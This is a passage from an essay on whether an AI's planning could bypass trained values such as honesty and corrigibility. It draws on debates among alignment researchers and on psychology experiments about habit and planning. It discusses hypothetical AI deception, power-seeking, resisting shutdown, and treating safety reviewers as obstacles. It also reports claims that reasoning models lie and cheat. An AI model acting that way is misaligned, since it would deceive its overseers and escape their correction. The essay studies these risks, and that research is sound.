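Anna's care could stop the scheme only because she imagined Ben's reaction. If she had seen the purchase merely as acting on good information about property, she might never have thought of Ben. Ruthenis raised this problem in an online discussion with a defender of shard theory. In the example, someone who dislikes spiders agrees to sleep in a haunted house to win a bet. They never picture the night in detail, so the dislike has no effect until they wake up with a spider on their nose. If they had put the dislike into words as one of their values, they could have asked beforehand whether the house was likely to have spiders. Ruthenis concludes from this that a mature planner can work from explicit knowledge of its values, without using the original heuristics.

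The defender agreed that the person has to think of spiders before the dislike can matter, but denied that an explicit rule could replace the dislike. Without it, the person would check the plan, notice that it involved spiders, and carry on. On this view, neither a brain nor a language model contains a separate planner. Planning is a series of ordinary learned responses, each taking the previous one's output as its input, much as a language model writes one token after another. This describes a chain of thought well, but leaves open whether a disposition stored in a model's weights will react to a plan deep in a long chain as it would to a direct request.

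In his comment on *Value Formation*, Turner doubted for a similar reason that heuristics would lose control. He suspected that general search first develops because heuristics use it. He also asked why a value concerned with people would ever lead to a plan in which people die. Ruthenis conceded that learned values would not lead a system to merge them into a single goal, but argued that training would push it to do so anyway, because merging helps in unfamiliar environments. If that pressure comes from training, we can learn less about it from watching people reflect on their values than his human examples suggest.

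The two sides also disagreed, without offering data, about how often people reason their way out of their values. The defender guessed that few children who learn not to kill and to be good friends abandon those values when they later adopt a broader moral theory. The defender suspected that even people who call themselves utilitarians still mostly decide by their old situational heuristics. Ruthenis accepted this about most people, but thought that some do act on abstract conclusions and that a superintelligence would too.

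### Why a better planner need not look for loopholes

Another worry is that any learned value has flaws, and that a powerful enough search will find plans that exploit them. Turner answers with the case of a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. If she makes him care about whether she *judges* that he is working hard, he can exploit any flaw in her judgement, and he will find more flaws as he gets cleverer. If she makes him care about working hard, he has no reason to look for plans that merely resemble hard work, because fooling himself wouldn't get any work done.

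Turner describes a planner with values of this kind that starts from an empty plan and considers a few changes at a time. It keeps a change if it predicts that the change will lead to more of what it values, and repeats this until it can't find an improvement. It never ranks every possible plan, so it is less likely to find strange plans that would mistakenly score highest. It can also plan its own thinking. Turner gives the example of a kind man who becomes abusive whenever he enters a certain holiday home. If he knows this about himself, he will stay away from the house while he can still choose.

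This is a good reason to think that planning alone doesn't corrupt a value. It is less useful for judging whether an AI has the right value to begin with. Developers reward a model for conduct that looks corrigible to them, so they are in the mother's position and may end up with a model like either child.

### Whether a trained flinch can become a value

In Soares's story, the AI's aversion to deception is a flinch that interrupts certain thoughts. Steven Byrnes objected, in a comment on *Deep Deceptiveness*, that the story decides the outcome in advance, because the AI applies all its intelligence to its research and none to being honest. If the AI also had a comparably strong desire to be honest with its operators, and endorsed that desire on reflection, it would search for subtle ways its plans might mislead people and be glad to find them in time.

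Byrnes used the example of a hot stove to suggest how a flinch might develop into such a desire. Someone who burns a hand comes to dislike the thought of touching the stove. The thought of *wanting* to touch it then also becomes unpleasant, because the two thoughts are closely connected. The person now has a preference about their own desires, which is a first step towards endorsing the aversion.

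Another commenter replied that deception is much harder to recognize than a stove. Training would attach flinches to whatever crude signs of deception the developers had managed to specify. To turn these flinches into a general desire for honesty, the AI would first have to notice them, investigate them and work out what they had in common. The same process of reflection leads to trouble in Soares's story, and the AI might well treat the flinches as obstacles.

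Byrnes saw no reason why research should win. Honesty gets in the way of research, but research also gets in the way of honesty, so a system could as easily turn against either. A stable balance is possible too. Suppose a system maximizes

log(A) + log(B)

where A and B measure how well it achieves each aim. The less it has of one, the more it gains from a little extra, so it will divide its effort between them, with no reason to get rid of either.

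The commenter still thought honesty was at a disadvantage, because a reward for research specifies a concrete result, while a ban on deception covers a large, vague category that a limited number of examples may fail to define. A third participant pointed out that poetry is just as hard to define, yet models learn to write it, and that people do learn to be honest. The commenter answered that models had learned poetry as part of a much broader task, predicting text, and that people have an innate tendency towards honesty and still deceive one another.

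Byrnes granted that penalties may be a poor way to teach honesty. If deception is unpleasant to think about, checking whether a plan is deceptive is unpleasant too, so a system may avoid checking. Rewarding honest conduct might work better, but the same reward can leave people with very different attitudes. Nearly everyone enjoys ice cream, but some people embrace the desire for it and others see it as an urge to resist. Byrnes did not know how to ensure that an AI would endorse what its training had rewarded. The exchange therefore supports the limited conclusion that a trained aversion can survive reflection, though it may have to survive a good deal of it before it is secure.

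### Dangerous plans and the systems that choose them

Soares also argued that deception is useful because of how the world is, whatever the AI is like. In January 2026 Turner, now a research scientist at Google DeepMind, criticized a broader version of this idea, in which the plans themselves are dangerous. Rob Bensinger had given an example in 2023. He considered a plan drawn at random from all the plans anyone could write down, with length affecting the odds. He argued that if we knew only that the plan would achieve some enormously ambitious technological goal, carrying it out would very probably kill everyone.

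Turner replied that an AI does not draw plans at random, and that any prediction about which plan it will carry out assumes something about how it selects plans. He compared two ways of choosing:

pure success: choose the plan with the highest probability of success

safe success: choose the plan with the highest probability of success among the safe plans

If the best plan overall has a 90 percent chance of success and the best safe plan has an 80 percent chance, the ten-point difference is the alignment tax, the chance of success given up to stay safe. The world determines the size of the tax, but a system's values, the plans that occur to it and what it refuses to do all affect whether it will accept that loss. The danger would lie entirely in the task only if no safe plan could succeed.

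One critic answered by comparing AI plans to gas in two connected containers. When the door between them is shut, about half the gas will be on each side, because nearly all arrangements of the particles are close to even. A device that sorted the particles could change that. Similarly, if nearly all successful plans are dangerous, that might be most of the reason a particular AI's plan is dangerous. The critic was unsure whether AI resembles the gas, but thought the possibility of a safe planner was not enough to show that it doesn't.

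Turner's argument is best read as shifting the burden of proof onto those who predict that advanced AI will choose dangerous plans. They have to defend that prediction as a claim about training. Turner did not claim that advanced AI will be safe, and he allowed that training a system hard for success might, by default, produce one that chooses dangerous plans, partly because so many successful plans are dangerous.

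People can reject a useful plan because it conflicts with their other values. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) observes that money would help with many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. He admits that he sometimes compromises on these values. Similarly, an employee who splits a purchase order to avoid an approval limit may still be unwilling to embezzle. That people get around minor rules is therefore weak evidence that they, or a similar AI, would seize power.

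For AI, Thorstad relies partly on an exchange with GPT-4o. He asked the model to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave moral reasons. This shows that the model understood more than the literal goal, but a short answer to an obvious moral question hardly tests what a system would do after long reasoning about a goal it was actually pursuing.

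### Single-minded and many-sided systems

In January 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued that predictions of power-seeking AI depend on an unstated assumption that the system pursues one narrow goal by consequentialist reasoning. He wrote that Anthropic's researchers have found models to be far more psychologically complex than that, and cited their work on introspection and on the personas models adopt. He did not rule out power-seeking, but regarded the claim that it is inevitable as the kind of tidy theory that experience with AI systems often contradicts.

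One critic replied that power-seeking is a well-supported pattern in markets, biology and computer security, and that models lacked it only because they were not yet very powerful. The critic argued that a system without it would be too weak for the most ambitious things people want from AI. Even if someone built a powerful system that didn't seek power, someone else could build a stronger one that did, probably with less effort.

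A defender of Amodei's position distinguished having an incentive from acting on it. A capable programming agent may understand that taking over the world would improve its chances of finishing the software. If training has shaped it to write code, and not to maximize the probability that the code gets written, it can accept that argument without acting on it. People need consequentialist reasoning to reach the Moon, but experts in established fields mostly see the right move at once, and someone who works everything out from first principles is often a novice.

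The critic thought a more instructive example was people in ruthless competition with no fixed limits, where consequentialist reasoning works best. This is a fair point about what such competition selects for, but it applies to a trained model only to the extent that its training resembles that competition. Someone else might also build a more dangerous system, but that is a separate problem and doesn't show that a disposition in the first system would fail. The critic's main claim is hard to test in advance, because the critic can dismiss any well-behaved system as not yet powerful enough.

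### Motives that reject acts

If learned values do control planning, developers need to know how accurate those values have to be. Joe Carlsmith thinks this depends on whether a motive concerns outcomes or acts. Accuracy matters less for an AI that refuses certain acts than for one that reshapes the whole future, because a future shaped by slightly wrong values might contain nothing that people care about.

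Someone with a rule against lying refuses to lie now, even when refusing will predictably lead them to tell five lies later. Carlsmith wants an AI to treat instructions the same way, checking whether each action follows its instructions now rather than trying to maximize instruction-following over time. An AI that maximized instruction-following would have the usual instrumental reason to resist being shut down.

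To show how much error this allows, Carlsmith imagines an AI that has learned "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some unusual cases. The AI is unsafe only if the difference matters in a situation where it could do serious harm. Two honest people also disagree about odd cases, and we can still trust both of them in most situations. Carlsmith suggests that refusing to seize power is more like labelling photographs of cats than searching for the most cat-like image possible. An image classifier can label new photographs reliably even though its concept of a cat differs slightly from ours, but the search would be more likely to expose the difference.

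The comparison works less well when the AI also has a long-term goal that conflicts with its refusals. Carlsmith accepts that developers will want some AIs to pursue such goals, and describes two main ways the refusals could then fail. The AI might find a harmful route that its rules don't cover, just as Anna might profit from Ben's secret without telling an outright lie. Or the rule might have too little weight, so a large enough gain outweighs it. Giving the rule unlimited weight would make the AI too cautious about breaking it to be much use.

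For these reasons Carlsmith would also limit the harmful options available to an AI, so that it has fewer to refuse. He expects the approach to work best for AIs of intermediate ability, which could then help make their successors safe. He thinks relying on the strange motives of smarter-than-human systems would be extremely dangerous, and he doesn't rule out the anti-naturality claim.

### Using deliberation to keep an agent to its instructions

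Seth Herd worries that models will reason their way out of their intended goals, but he has also proposed using reasoning to keep them aligned with those goals, which he calls "System 2 alignment". People avoid many mistakes by thinking about the consequences before an important decision. Developers have commercial reasons to make agents do the same, since a careless agent can waste money or embarrass its owner, and Herd expects developers to reuse the same methods for safety.

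The method he develops most is review. Before an agent uses a tool, adopts a new subgoal or stores a new belief, a separate check compares the step with its instructions or a written set of principles. The check can be more thorough when more is at stake. It would look for harmful actions and for changes in the agent's thinking that could later alter its goals, such as deciding that "person" covers anything sentient or adopting a subgoal of hiding a plan from people. This addresses the gap in Anna's case by making the agent consider consequences it might otherwise never have imagined.

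Herd would have a fresh copy of the model, or a different model, review the agent's plan. An agent that has just reasoned its way to a plan will usually approve it if asked, but a reviewer that hasn't gone through the same reasoning may not. The reviewer needs to understand the agent's chain of thought, and Herd fears that heavy training could make the written reasoning a poor guide to what the model is computing. A fresh copy might still be able to interpret it, but he is not sure.

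OpenAI had already used a related method, called deliberative alignment, which it announced in December 2024. Its researchers first trained a model on examples of reasoning that referred to the company's safety rules, then rewarded answers that another model rated as complying with them. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user hides a forbidden request in a cipher. The model decodes the request while reasoning, identifies it as forbidden, and refuses. Deliberation lets the model apply a trained rule to a case that it might have gotten wrong if it had answered at once. Herd found the results convincing but modest, and noted that the model had no strong goals of its own that conflicted with the rules.

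For agents that do have such goals, Herd suggests that the central goal should be to do what the authorized user means, and to check before doing anything the user might regret. He doesn't estimate how likely this is to work. He also leaves unsolved what happens after the reviewer rejects a plan. The agent still has the reasoning that led it to the plan, and telling it to do something else may have little effect. Depending on how developers build the system, Herd writes, the agent might regard the reviewer as a valued conscience or as a meddling "thought editor".

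## The view that the comparison misdescribes people or models

Ruthenis and the shard theorists disagree about whether a plan can depart from the learned values behind it, but they agree that simple reflexes grow into heuristics and then into a general ability to plan, and that a trained AI might develop in a similar way. Some critics reject this shared account because they doubt that people plan this way. Steven Byrnes rejects it because he thinks language models get their abilities from a source that has no counterpart in people.

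### Long-term planning as a set of routines

Elias Schmied made the objection about people in an essay written in January 2023 and published in 2026. Schmied thinks long-term planning is a collection of separate behaviours, which people pick up from others and perform because they are normal or admired. For example, teenagers about to finish school start comparing colleges. Most of them do it because everyone around them does, or because it suits the kind of person they want to be, though an observer could describe it as working towards a career.

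Byrnes gave the example of someone who looks forward to a certain cake and orders it well in advance. He attributed this to the brain predicting, from its model of the world, that ordering leads to cake. Schmied enjoys cake just as much but has never thought of ordering food a week ahead. Schmied suspects Byrnes simply learned from other people that ordering ahead is something one does when thinking about food. The reward also arrives a week after the order, which seems too late for the brain to connect the two.

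In Schmied's view, the brain never solves this timing problem, and people rely on culture instead. People who happened to follow useful routines did well and gained status, so others copied them, and over thousands of years this filled human cultures with behaviour that looks purposeful. The role of start-up founder, for instance, provides a ready-made story about goals and a set of habits such as working hard and asking for help. If this is right, there may be no simple core of agency for AI training to produce by chance. A system would learn its planning routines one at a time, and they would be easier to see than a planner that had developed inside it.

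Schmied relies mostly on introspection and admits knowing little about the relevant research. The devaluation experiments rule out a broad version of the claim, since a rat that stops pressing the lever for spoiled food did not learn to do so from other rats. But those experiments cover minutes or hours, and Schmied accepts that people are flexible in their immediate surroundings.

A simpler answer to the timing problem is that a planner doesn't need to have been rewarded for ordering cake, just as the driver who hears about roadworks on the radio doesn't need to have encountered them. Someone who learns that the bakery needs a week's notice can use that fact immediately. Other people supplied the fact, but they don't have to teach every plan that uses it. Schmied's own case does show that a plan may never occur to someone who has everything needed to make it.

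### Deliberation as a habit of thought

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, develop a similar idea into a general theory of human behaviour. They treat a person as an actor with something like a language model in the brain, who acts by continuing a pattern. In simplified form, the person draws each thought from a distribution

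next thought ~ p( · | situation, relevant memories, thoughts so far)

where p is the person's learned tendency to continue such sequences. The last item in the sequence is an action. Suppose Alice is hungry, likes apples, and sees an apple and a banana. The likely continuation is that she eats the apple. If she also remembers a friend asking her to save it, the likely continuation is that she eats the banana. The theory requires no stored rewards or fixed preferences.

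On this account, a person can decide by asking one of two series of questions. In the first, they ask what the options are, what each would lead to, and which is best. This is planning in the sense used here. In the second, they ask what kind of situation this is, what kind of person they are, and what such a person does in such a situation. Leibo and colleagues think the second series guides most conduct. They regard the first as a practice some communities teach and enforce, as when a journal rejects an economist's paper for ignoring the standard theory of rational choice.

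On this view, deliberation is just a long sequence. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. "Ten cents" comes to mind at once as the ball's price, but writing out the equations gives five cents. Leibo and colleagues hold that the person has learned to keep thinking when two continuations compete, and they deny that a separate reasoning system corrects the first answer. Holding digits in memory breaks up long sequences but not short ones, which would explain why people fall back on habit when they have something else to remember.

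As evidence, they cite a study of expert bow makers among the Hadza, a hunting people in Tanzania. The Hadza get most of their meat with these bows, yet the makers did not know about some of the trade-offs in bow design. Most justified their choices by saying that this was the Hadza way or that the elders had taught them. If they had designed bows by predicting how each design would perform, they should have known more about these trade-offs.

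The theory also allows for planning. If a person has the goal of maximizing a company's quarterly profit in mind, the most likely continuation will be a series of steps that serve it. The theory is hard to test because it fits both habit and planning. Planning described this way is still planning, because someone who has learned to ask where each option leads can ask this about an option that nobody has considered before. And if people do work like language models, then people and models are more alike than proponents of the argument from human planning assumed.

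One part of the theory counts against the argument. Leibo and colleagues distinguish explicit norms, which a person can state and recall, from implicit ones, which repetition has built into the brain. Reasoning can remove an explicit norm. For example, someone may feel obliged to give money to the distant poor, then reflect that much richer people don't give, and stop feeling obliged. Leibo and colleagues claim that reasoning cannot remove an implicit norm, which changes only through further repetition. They compare this to the finding that changing a model's weights shapes its behaviour more robustly than instructing it in a prompt. If they are right, a model whose training has built in a disposition to accept correction should keep that disposition when it meets a clever argument against it.

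That claim is too strong when applied to conduct. Much of the evidence for it concerns judgements, such as moral verdicts that people keep even when they can't defend them. A person can act against a feeling that persists. Ruthenis's camper still felt alarmed by the crunching sounds but stayed in the forest.

### Reasoning as justification

Leibo and colleagues draw on psychologists who believe that reasoning mostly defends choices people have already made. Jonathan Haidt found that people often go on condemning an act after failing to give a sound reason for condemning it. Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that reasoning serves mainly to persuade others and to judge their arguments. This would explain why people who fail an abstract logic puzzle apply the same rule correctly in an argument, and why they accept weak reasons for their own views when nobody is likely to object.

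In an experiment by Kahan and colleagues, participants read a table of results whose largest number suggested the wrong conclusion, so they had to compare ratios to reach the right one. Some were told the table was about a skin cream and others that it was about a ban on guns. Skill with numbers normally helps with such a task, but when the correct answer went against a participant's politics, the same skill made it easier to explain the answer away. In another study, people who had to do a second mental task stopped producing justifications for their moral judgements but kept the judgements.

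If all reasoning worked like this, it would supply excuses for habits and never override them. Language models also often settle on an answer before they write out their reasoning. Reasoning of this kind would not override an AI's trained habit of accepting correction, but it could also serve a learned habit of finishing tasks, by producing plausible grounds for thinking that a restriction didn't apply.

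Fiery Cushman, who ran the two-step experiments with Morris, replied that rationalizing can be useful. Habits, instincts and norms contain information that people can't put into words. When someone invents a reason for what they just did, they turn some of that information into a belief they can use in later planning, even if the reason wasn't the real cause. The camper did this when she decided that her alarm was about predators. Justifying an action can also lead a person to set a habit aside.

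### Cases of invention

Invention is a hard case for all these accounts. Byrnes points out in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* that people have roughly the same brains as their ancestors in Pleistocene Africa. Yet they have since created science, technology and industry with nobody to copy. Schmied and Leibo could answer that no individual planned most of this. The Hadza bow, for example, may have developed through small changes that hunters copied because they worked, without anyone knowing why.

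This explanation is less convincing for linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices. When Arthur Cayley and Hermann Grassmann worked on it in the nineteenth century, they could not learn the finished subject from their elders. Their education gave them methods of proof and perhaps a habit of looking for general structures, but they had to develop concepts it did not contain and check whether those concepts did what was needed. The desire to justify a conclusion also explains only part of this work. A mathematician may start from a conclusion and look for reasons, but wanting it to be true doesn't make the proof valid.

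People can therefore learn planning from their culture and still use it to reach results that the culture lacks, which is enough to support the argument from human planning. But the critics give reason to expect such planning to be rare and uneven. For example, someone who readily plans around a traffic jam may never think of planning around an approval limit.

### Abilities that come from imitation

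Byrnes accepts that people plan, and he credits human achievement to reinforcement learning combined with planning. He sees only two workable explanations for a system doing something impressive: consequentialist reasoning and imitation. A system that imitates does what a skilled person would do in the same situation. He thinks language models get nearly all their abilities from imitation.

In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes explains why he thinks people never learn in quite the way language models do. Training a model on text where the next letter is "a" makes it more likely to write "a" in that context, so a prediction turns directly into an action. A person who predicts a friend's next word expects a sound, but saying the word requires commands to the mouth. People also imitate only when they want to. Someone may take up skateboarding because a person they admire does it, and avoid it if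 a person they despise does.

Byrnes attributes about 99 percent of a model's competence to imitation, and illustrates this with numbers he admits are guesses. In his example, a model with random weights has a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of writing a correct proof of a difficult result. Learning to predict text raises the chance to 0.1 percent, training on people's preferences raises it to 1 percent, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers raises it to 30 percent. The first step doubles the chance about 156 times, and the other two together double it about 8 times, so by this count imitation accounts for 95 percent rather than 99. Many of the first 156 doublings would come from learning to write readable mathematics. The last few turn a model that nearly always fails into one that often succeeds, so counting doublings may understate what reinforcement learning adds to a model's ability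 to plan.

Byrnes thinks imitation also explains why today's models are mild. Most of the people they imitate behave decently, even when they could gain by doing otherwise. In people this decency comes from innate social instincts, which restrain a planner that would otherwise be ruthless. Byrnes imagines someone without these instincts who sees a man queueing for ice cream. This person learns that queueing gets you ice cream, but feels no pull to do as others do. A system that learns from reward alone would be in the same position, and trying to teach it that lying is bad would instead teach it that getting caught is bad.

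Byrnes expects further training to make models less mild. Text prediction leaves a model with a good deal of decent behaviour, a little that would turn to betrayal if that were advantageous, and a lot that is incoherent or bad-tempered. Rewarding pleasant answers removes the incoherent behaviour but can't separate the first two kinds, because they look the same. Rewarding success at hard problems then favours whatever works, including deceit. Byrnes calls this sketch oversimplified and supports it with users' reports that reasoning models lie and cheat more than earlier ones.

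If Byrnes is right, people are a poor guide to present models in two respects. Models mostly lack the ability that people use to reason past a habit. They also lack the instincts that restrain people, and only imitate the resulting behaviour. This doesn't reassure Byrnes, because he thinks superintelligence will require going far beyond anything in human data. He expects that either language models will never do this and developers will eventually build another kind of AI that can, or someone will modify language models so that they can. In both cases, he expects the new ability to come from consequentialist reasoning, and the system to be ruthless unless someone finds a way to prevent it.

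### Whether imitation can include invention

Victor Levoso, who took the optimists' side for the sake of argument, replied that people invent things, so a good enough imitator of people would too. It might learn both how people develop new ideas and their social restraint. Levoso also pointed out that reinforcement learning makes up a growing part of training, so evidence that most ability comes from imitation may not stay relevant for long. Byrnes had already conceded that his estimate might stop being true if developers scaled up this training, in which case he would worry more about deception.

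Byrnes answered the point about invention with the example of Joe, who spends a month learning category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. A model can imitate Joe before and after the month, but Byrnes thinks it can't learn the process that changed him well enough to apply it to a subject that doesn't exist yet. Levoso suggested that people who forgot everything after an hour might still invent things by keeping careful notes. Byrnes thought this hopeless, because if a long line of people who had never heard of linear algebra each got an hour and the previous person's notes, none of them would have time to absorb the concepts, let alone add to them.

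In the discussion of *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, a March 2026 post, Byrnes applied the same reasoning to language models. His example was a model trained on text with all linear algebra removed and then given a textbook on the subject. Its weights stay fixed while it reads, so for every new token it has to make sense of the textbook from scratch in a single pass. A pass has a limited number of steps, and understanding the later concepts requires first understanding the earlier ones. Byrnes predicted that the model would fail to solve hard problems that went beyond the book.

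One commenter replied that a model can preserve its progress in its own writing. Once it has worked out what a matrix is, it can write an explanation that it can understand quickly in later passes, and reinforcement learning could teach it to write explanations that work well for it. Byrnes answered that such an explanation is just more textbook material. The commenter agreed that current models were bad at this kind of learning but thought more training might be enough, though nobody had tested this.

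Another commenter questioned whether continued learning would wear away a model's decency. People interpret new experience through the values they already hold, which often strengthens those values, and developers could keep training a model's character while it learned. The commenter thought this would more likely than not work. Byrnes used the argument from his sealed-box example, that the standard for deciding which new ideas to keep eventually outweighs the original training. This is a serious problem for a system left alone for centuries, but developers who keep intervening could also correct the standard.

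### The proofs of autumn 2026

In the March discussion, Byrnes also wrote that mathematicians seemed to agree that language models had not come up with useful new concepts. Early in 2026 he told the podcast host Liron, in *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, that models struggle more the further a task is from anything people have done or written about. He admitted that the models' abilities would probably have surprised him if he had tried to predict them.

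OpenAI's own researchers said something similar for a while. In May, Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* quoted Sébastien Bubeck, who leads the company's work on mathematics, as saying that the company's model had not invented anything "fundamentally new". In August, The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* quoted Noam Brown, another OpenAI researcher, as saying that Astra, the company's model, was not building new branches of mathematics or posing interesting conjectures.

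On October 6, OpenAI released solutions to 372 open problems, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot had proposed in 2002. The conjecture concerns large sets of equations of the form

xᵢ − xⱼ = bᵢⱼ (mod p)

where "mod p" means that only remainders after division by p matter. Suppose some choice of values satisfies 99 percent of the equations. The conjecture states that even finding values that satisfy 1 percent is NP-hard, which means at least as hard as a huge class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. It implies that for many practical problems even a slightly better approximation than the standard one is out of reach.

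Proofs in this area often depend on a code, which stores information with enough repetition that a checker can test it by reading only a few places. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) published the first reactions of his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards the conjecture for years. She found the paper almost unreadable, but wrote that it "invents a completely new bizarre code" through a strange recursive construction, neither of the codes she would have expected. The proof-checking program Lean confirmed the result.

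By the end of October, Moshkovitz had studied the proof closely with other specialists, including Khot. In a talk announcement on Aaronson's blog, she still described the code as the proof's innovation, but now called it "Hadamard with a noise test". The Hadamard code is a standard tool in the field, so the construction was closer to existing work than it had first appeared.

People were also close to the result. Dor Minzer and two doctoral students at MIT had proved a weaker relative of the conjecture, and Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that they rushed to publish when they heard rumours of an AI proof. Their proof also used a new code, according to *7年心血恐被AI抢先* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu. The AI proof therefore went beyond what people had written, though they were making progress too.

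Aaronson reports that OpenAI tried a general model, not one built for mathematics, on about 4,000 problems. It solved roughly a tenth of them, with about three hours of heavy computation for each solution. So the model had to define an unfamiliar object and prove things about it within a few hours, without anyone teaching it the object first. This is a small version of what Byrnes thought models could hardly do, but it is still far from the linear algebra experiment, because the model knew the surrounding field and needed only one new construction.

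More results followed in November. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalized Riemann Hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean code. Three days later, according to Aaronson (2026) in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP and VNP differ. Since the 1970s, mathematicians had regarded this algebraic question as a warm-up for P versus NP. The length of the first proof suggests that models can build on their own earlier results for a long time, at least when a program checks every step.

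These proofs make it hard to argue that language models can only do what people in their training data would have done. If a model can find a construction that surprises a specialist, it might also find an undocumented way around a rule. But mathematics is an unusually favourable case, because the problem is stated exactly and a checker can reject every mistake. A model looking for a way around its developers would have neither advantage.

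Nobody has tested Byrnes's larger prediction, which is about whole new fields built one on another without human help. He could also accept the proofs and conclude that reinforcement learning now contributes more to models' abilities than he estimated. He would then expect models to become more ruthless as they become more inventive. The proofs don't show which stage of training made them possible, so a better test would be to give copies of one model different amounts of reinforcement learning, then compare what they can invent and how honestly they behave.

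## What habits fix when people plan

One premise of the argument from human planning is that planning is separate enough from habit to bypass it. Shard theorists doubt this because they think learned values influence every plan. Psychologists have tested related ideas by having people make short sequences of choices for money, and they disagree about whether habit and planning compete or are parts of one process. If they compete, a habit has no influence on the plan that displaces it. But if they are parts of one process, habits contribute to each plan, and an aversion learned long ago may still count against an idea the person has never had before.

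### Habits and plans as rivals

*Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2018) describes the best-known account of rivalry between habit and planning, which Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed in 2005. In this account, the habit system and the planning system each estimate an action's value and how uncertain that estimate is. Planning is uncertain because nobody can think through every possible future, and the habit system's stored values are uncertain while they rest on little experience. The person acts on the more certain estimate. This would explain why long practice turns plans into habits.

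Kool and colleagues argue that people also weigh the effort of planning against its rewards. In one experiment, rewards were five times as large on some trials as on others, and people planned more on those trials. Uncertainty alone can't explain this, because larger rewards don't make either estimate more accurate. The effect appeared only in a version of the task where planning earned more money. Larger rewards made no difference in the original two-step task, where planners earn no more than people who follow habit. If this carries over to rules, people should be most willing to plan when following a rule would mean a large loss and thinking could reduce it.

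Experiments with rats give some support to the idea that habit and goal-directed control compete. After long training, a rat may keep pressing a lever for food it no longer values, but it soon stops if pressing actually delivers that food. Damage to the brain areas behind goal-directed control weakens this effect. Balleine and Dezfouli (2019), in *Hierarchical Action Control*, take this as evidence that goal-directed control can hold a habit back, but they doubt that competition explains everything. Habitual movements are often so fast that they may be over before planning begins, and nobody knows whether anything in the brain decides between the two systems.

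### Plans that call up routines

Habits and planning form a hierarchy instead of competing if habits are chains of actions that a planner selects as a unit. Dezfouli and Balleine (2013), in *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits*, tested this idea with 15 people, who each completed 270 trials of a two-step task. Pressing one of two keys brought up one of two slot machines, the usual one 70 percent of the time, and a second key press could then win money. If someone wins by pressing left and then right, they may press left again on the next trial but get the other machine. The earlier win is no guide to this machine, so a person who chose each key press separately would have no special reason to press right. Yet participants who had just won and repeated their first key press also tended to repeat the second, as if they had chosen both in advance. Morris and Cushman later found model-free choice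 alongside such routines.

Routines also make longer plans possible. Botvinick and Weinstein (2014), in *Model-based hierarchical reinforcement learning and human action control*, describe a planner that has a summary of how each routine usually ends, how long it takes and how rewarding it is. For example, buying cinema tickets online might succeed 95 percent of the time, fail 3 percent of the time because the film has sold out, and fail 2 percent because the website hangs. The planner can use this summary without simulating each click. In simulations of an agent crossing a set of rooms, planning from doorway to doorway took far fewer steps than planning each move. When the researchers made the agent prone to losing its place, it could find a route by skipping the details but fail when it planned each move.

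This shortcut can both help and hurt rule-keeping. Drivers stop at red lights out of habit, so they will do so on a new route even if they never thought about traffic lights while planning it. But a planner who skips the details may miss the one that would have put them off, like the person who agreed to a night in a haunted house without thinking of spiders.

### Planning a few steps, then relying on habit

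A third account puts cached values inside the planning calculation itself. Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, propose that a person predicts the first few steps of a plan and then uses a cached value for everything after that. If the person looks k steps ahead, the value of taking action *a* in situation *s* is

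Q(s, a) = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁ + γᵏ × Q_habit(s′, a′)

The rewards the person predicts at each step are r₀, r₁ and so on, and s′ is the situation they expect to reach after k steps. Q_habit(s′, a′) is the cached value of the best action there. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. When k is 0, only the cached value is left, so the person acts from habit. When k is large enough to reach the end of the problem, the person plans everything. Most planning would fall in between.

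To test this, Keramati and colleagues added a third stage to the two-step task. A first choice led to one of two second screens, where another choice led to one of four final screens, and only one of the four held a reward. Each choice had a common result, which followed 70 percent of the time, and a rare one. The three methods lead to different first choices after a win:

| First result, then second result, on the winning trial | Full planning | One step, then habit | Habit alone |
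|---|---|---|---|
| Common, common | repeat | repeat | repeat |
| Common, rare | switch | repeat | repeat |
| Rare, common | switch | switch | repeat |
| Rare, rare | repeat | switch | repeat |

After a win, a full planner heads for the final screen that held the reward. Someone who plans one step heads for the second screen, which came just before it, because the win has raised that screen's cached value. Someone acting from habit alone repeats whatever they did before the win.

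Thirty students took part, half with two seconds for each choice and half with 0.7 seconds. In both groups, a mixture of full planning and one-step planning explained the first choices best, and adding habit alone to the mixture was unnecessary. The hurried group relied more on one-step planning. At the second screen, where only one step remained, the estimated weight of habit was 0.37 for the slower group and 0.59 for the hurried one. The groups were small, and in the slower one the evidence for one-step planning was weak after wins. But the results are hard to explain unless people used some stored value at the point where planning stopped. No money was available on the way to the second screen, so people who looked one step ahead without using a stored value would have had no preference between the first choices.

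Some people seem to adjust how much habit influences their choices even under time pressure. In *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure*, a 2026 study, participants who had learned a sequence of actions had 600 milliseconds to respond. The sequence sometimes suited their goal and sometimes conflicted with it. Statistical models of their choices suggested that at least half of the participants adjusted the habit's influence according to whether it suited the goal.

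### A forbidden door

An invented example shows what the formula implies for rules. Someone can take a permitted route, which has a value of 10, or go through a forbidden door. People have scolded them at the door so often that going through it has a cached value of −20. They have also enjoyed visiting the room behind it by invitation, so the room has a cached value of 12. Nothing good or bad happens on the way, and later rewards count in full.

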